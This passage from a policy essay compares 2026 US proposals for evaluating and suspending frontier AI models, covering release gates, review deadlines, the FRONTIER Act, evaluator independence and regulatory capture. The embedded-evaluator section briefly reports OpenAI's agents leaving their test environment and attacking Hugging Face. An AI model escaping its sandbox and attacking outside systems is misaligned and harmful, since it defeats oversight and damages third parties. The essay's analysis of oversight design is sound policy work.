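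Requiring approval before sale is easier to enforce than requiring companies to report results, because the company has to come to the regulator. To enforce the reporting law, the FDA must find each missing result, write to the sponsor and decide whether to start a case. Under the approval law, it can withhold approval until the company sends the evidence, and the company loses money every day it waits. An agency with few lawyers can do this more easily than it can win hundreds of cases.

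Under New York's law, no official sees an employer's audit before the employer uses the tool. Europe's car rules required approval before sale but still failed, because the evidence that manufacturers had to provide was a poor guide to emissions on the road. Firms that need approval to sell have a reason to pass whatever test the law sets, which makes a weak test more damaging. Once a car was approved, the manufacturer could cite the approval as proof that the car was clean.

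For frontier models, this is another reason to base any gate on cyberattack evaluations rather than on today's tests for loss of control. A gate would also have less force over AI than over drugs or cars, because a developer can use its model internally or release the weights from abroad. A car maker earns nothing from a car it can't sell, and an unapproved drug has to cross a border. Refusing market access would put the most pressure on developers that need customers in the country.

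## Which designs hold up when companies race?

A rule holds up in a race if a developer can't get ahead by rushing its tests, stalling the evaluator or hiring a lenient one. Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would have outsiders evaluate the most capable models. The proposals differ on who has to act to stop a release and what happens if the evaluation is late, and these details would strongly influence how developers behave under pressure.

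### The main proposals

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI would have a deadline for its review and could not block a release. An auditor hired by the developer would check the developer's compliance once a year. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection. Khan thinks this liability would make the other duties effective, but the blueprint states it only as a principle, with no workable legal standard.

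The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets three tiers of requirements for frontier developers. Every developer must publish a report before or when it releases a model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must retain a licensed independent verification organization, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use, and reports at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model by emergency order if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously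 injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic circulated its draft bill privately in October, so the details come from press reports. CNA reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but only a federal judge could suspend a model. This seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June, which, according to Khan, would let the government block or reverse any deployment that failed its tests.

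Other proposals would set conditions for release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval first, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. In 2024 the institute had recommended that developers be required to prove a system is suitable for release, and that government or accredited auditors have the power to prohibit its release.

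The table compares the designs. The last column describes release gates in general, since the bills differ in their details.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act to stop a release?** | CAISI has no power to stop it | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department, then a judge | Nobody; the developer must wait for approval |
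| **What if the evaluator is late?** | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer waits |
| **Who chooses and pays the evaluator?** | CAISI evaluates; the developer hires the yearly auditor | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer pays a registered evaluator | Depends on the bill |
| **What does stalling gain?** | A release before the results | More time before an unfavourable finding | More time before an unfavourable finding | Nothing; it delays the developer's own release |

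### Where the bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The Senate came closest to a bipartisan deal in September, when Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof under the draft that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. The negotiators had not settled what role courts would play in blocking a model. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) notes that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

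A general duty to take reasonable steps can cover dangers that no test measures yet. But Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and a developer racing to release a model would probably interpret the word in its own favor. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes, as the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out. Cruz still hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes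 select committee on AI*.

Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The original version would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

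### One late evaluation under three rules

Suppose an evaluator needs five weeks with full access to a model, and the developer wants to release it four weeks after handing it over. Each week of delay costs the developer $67 million in revenue, as in the earlier example. For the first week, the developer could also withhold some records the evaluator needs to start, perhaps while its lawyers argue about confidentiality.

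| Rule | Developer cooperates | Developer withholds records for a week | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release gate** | Release after 5 weeks, with the evaluation complete | Release after 6 weeks, with the evaluation complete | $67 million |
| **Four-week deadline, counted from handover** | Release after 4 weeks, with 80% of the work done | Release after 4 weeks, with 60% of the work done | Nothing |
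| **Four-week deadline, counted from full access** | Release after 4 weeks, with 80% of the work done | Release after 5 weeks, with 80% of the work done | $67 million |

If the deadline is counted from the day the developer hands over the model, the developer can benefit by delaying full access, because the release date stays the same and the evaluator has less time to find a problem. Companies that expect a bad result have the most reason to delay. Counting from the day the evaluator gets full access removes this advantage, though developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about when that was. The FDA deals with a similar problem by checking new drug applications for completeness before its review clock starts.

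A release gate is the only one of the three rules that always produces a finished evaluation, but it makes the developer pay for the evaluator's delays too. If the evaluator is short of staff and finishes eight weeks late, the developer loses more than $500 million and would have good reason to lobby for abolishing the gate. A deadline limits this cost and gives the evaluator a reason to finish.

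A law could combine the two by stopping the clock when the developer causes a delay and letting it run when the evaluator does. When time runs out, the law could let the developer release the model only to a limited group of customers while the evaluator finishes, much as OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions. A limited release would not work for open-weight models, for which a gate without a deadline is easier to justify.

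### Stopping a model after release

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely mainly on stopping a model once someone has identified it as dangerous. Neither appears to require a finished evaluation before release. A very large developer that releases a major model every two months could release three models between scheduled reports. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this gap by letting the government demand extra assessments at any time. A verification organization must also report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

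Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension could follow quickly:

1. The verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and has up to 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
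3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order by making a new finding.

Anthropic's draft gives the evaluator the same 72 hours, but the Commerce Department must then persuade a judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* confirms that the department could not act alone, even if it found an imminent risk. The model would therefore stay available until the judge ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would go offline while the developer challenged the order. A few days could matter a great deal if the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

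The FRONTIER Act may also allow earlier action. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the Secretary could arguably suspend a model over an existing serious risk without showing that harm is about to happen. These differences help explain why Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft weaker.

Stalling could still be profitable under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that denies the verification organization access faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. If its model earns $9.6 million a day and it expects an honest assessment to lead to a 45-day suspension, it could pay $45 million in fines to protect about $430 million in revenue. It could not rely on this for long, because the organization must report any limits on its access and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance. Defying an emergency order would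 be much riskier, because the fine rises to $10 million a day and anyone who wilfully violates the order could face ten years in prison.

### A market for evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fail.

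Private regulators could help with the shortage of expertise, because they can pay more than a government agency and change their methods without waiting for a new rule. But they can attract customers by being lenient, and the government can prevent this only if it can measure results well. It could check a regulator's claims about cyberattack risk by running its own tests on a few models, but it has no reliable way to check claims about loss of control.

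The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations would work much like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Each organization proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, so a developer could look for the one with the least demanding tests. The bill has several protections against this. The government must find every part of an applicant's plan adequate, neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result of the yearly audit, and the organization sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. An organization also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

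Evaluators may still be lenient to win repeat business, because a developer that can't pay for a favourable report can replace an evaluator that writes an unfavourable one. The resulting bias can be large. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did.

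The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the results don't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than evaluating a frontier model. Even so, this is the best evidence that a developer should not choose its own evaluator.

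Congress could adopt the same approach by having very large developers pay into a fund and letting the Commerce Department assign the evaluators. Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, so even then a verification organization might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. She suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run evaluator could be faster and more independent if Congress gives it enough staff.

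The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few might enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection removes a major reason to be careful, so the government would have to examine their work more closely.

### Evaluators inside the company

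An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months or years and watches models as staff train, test and use them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Embedding AI evaluators would avoid much of the queue before a release, because they would already know the model and have access to its records. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed OpenAI's agents leaving their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

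Two evaluators at each of five developers would cost only $3.5 million a year, at IFP's average of $350,000 per person. They would not have time to run every specialised test, but they could tell a central team where to look.

Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff may start to see things as the company does. In 2014, journalists published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former bank examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had stationed at Goldman Sachs. The recordings seemed to show her colleagues hesitating to challenge the bank, though the New York Fed rejected her allegations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could set a similar limit for inspectors at AI companies.

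Embedding also does little if the developer can remove the evaluator or control what the evaluator reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that the companies themselves set the limits of their recent transparency commitments. The groups want independent evaluation to be compulsory before both internal and public deployment. A legal right for evaluators to report directly to the regulator, without the developer's consent, would therefore matter more than being based in the developer's office.

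### Requiring a plan rather than a result

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate companies. A government can require a particular technology, such as a filter, or a particular result, such as a limit on emissions. If companies differ too much for a single technology and results are hard to measure, it can use the approach the paper examines, which is to require each company to identify its own risks and follow a plan to control them. American seafood safety rules work this way. A processor has to work out where contamination could occur, set limits such as a maximum temperature, and keep records showing that it stayed within them.

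Frontier AI fits this description well, and California's SB 53 is largely a management-based rule. Such rules can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories subject to state planning requirements reduced their toxic releases more than other factories, though the effect seemed to last only about six years.

A company is most likely to plan well when doing so serves its interests. A factory saves money by wasting fewer chemicals, but a developer that plans a longer evaluation may lose customers. A planning rule alone therefore only weakly restrains a developer in a close race, because it can write a plan that suits its release schedule.

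The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework, and the verification organization judges whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. A vague framework that may satisfy SB 53 could fail this assessment. However, the organization can only recommend changes. The bill fines a developer that doesn't respond to a recommendation, but it doesn't expressly fine one that responds and declines to follow it. The department could close this gap through its regulations.

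### Capture and entrenched incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. The risk is high in AI because the companies have most of the expertise. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI design its tests with developers and keep updating the tests. Khan warns that a body with this much freedom is constantly open to influence from whichever party knows the most. She would require public consultation and a stated reason for each change to a binding rule. The FRONTIER Act requires public notice and comment for its regulations. This process is slower, but it makes private influence harder.

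Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies too much on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved. Anthropic's June framework is modeled on aviation, so legislators who copy the framework should give the regulator enough experts of its own to check what developers say.

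Strict rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. But the fee, earlier estimated at $2.8 million per model, would be small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, the minimum for a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act. Delay could hurt a start-up more than the fee, particularly if evaluators served established developers first, so a fair queue would probably help it more than a lower fee.

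The FRONTIER Act would exempt some start-ups that spend heavily on AI, because it covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending. A company that has spent $8 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not need a framework or an auditor. Anthropic's June framework would cover that company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Spending is the better test because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

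The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter system is probably the proposal with the greatest risk of favouritism. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would have to grant a charter to each AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and that charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies with experienced lobbyists would have an advantage whenever Congress voted on a charter. However, the plan does not simply favour incumbents, because it would also break up some of the largest companies.

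### Could a government misuse the power to block?

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. The Trump administration has already used its powers against Anthropic, a developer with which it was in dispute. According to CNA, it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The suspension may not have been political, since the models had serious cyber capabilities.

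A release gate is especially easy to misuse because officials can harm a company by not making a decision, without having to claim that the model is dangerous or defend that claim in court. A review deadline protects the developer because the government has to give a reason by then to stop the release. This is probably the best argument for a deadline, even though some models will be released before their evaluations are complete.

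The FRONTIER Act would require the government to justify a final order in a written finding and to give Congress a copy of any order within three days. These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid this limit by giving another reason for a restriction, such as a threat from foreign spies.

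However, the protection is weak before a final order. The Secretary must consult the department's AI security official but doesn't need that official's agreement, and can choose who conducts the hearing. A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A politically motivated order could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's suspension in June.

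Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first, but that leaves a dangerous model available in the meantime. Congress could let the Secretary act immediately but have the order expire unless a judge confirms it within two weeks. Emergency orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side already have a similar limit, normally 14 days.
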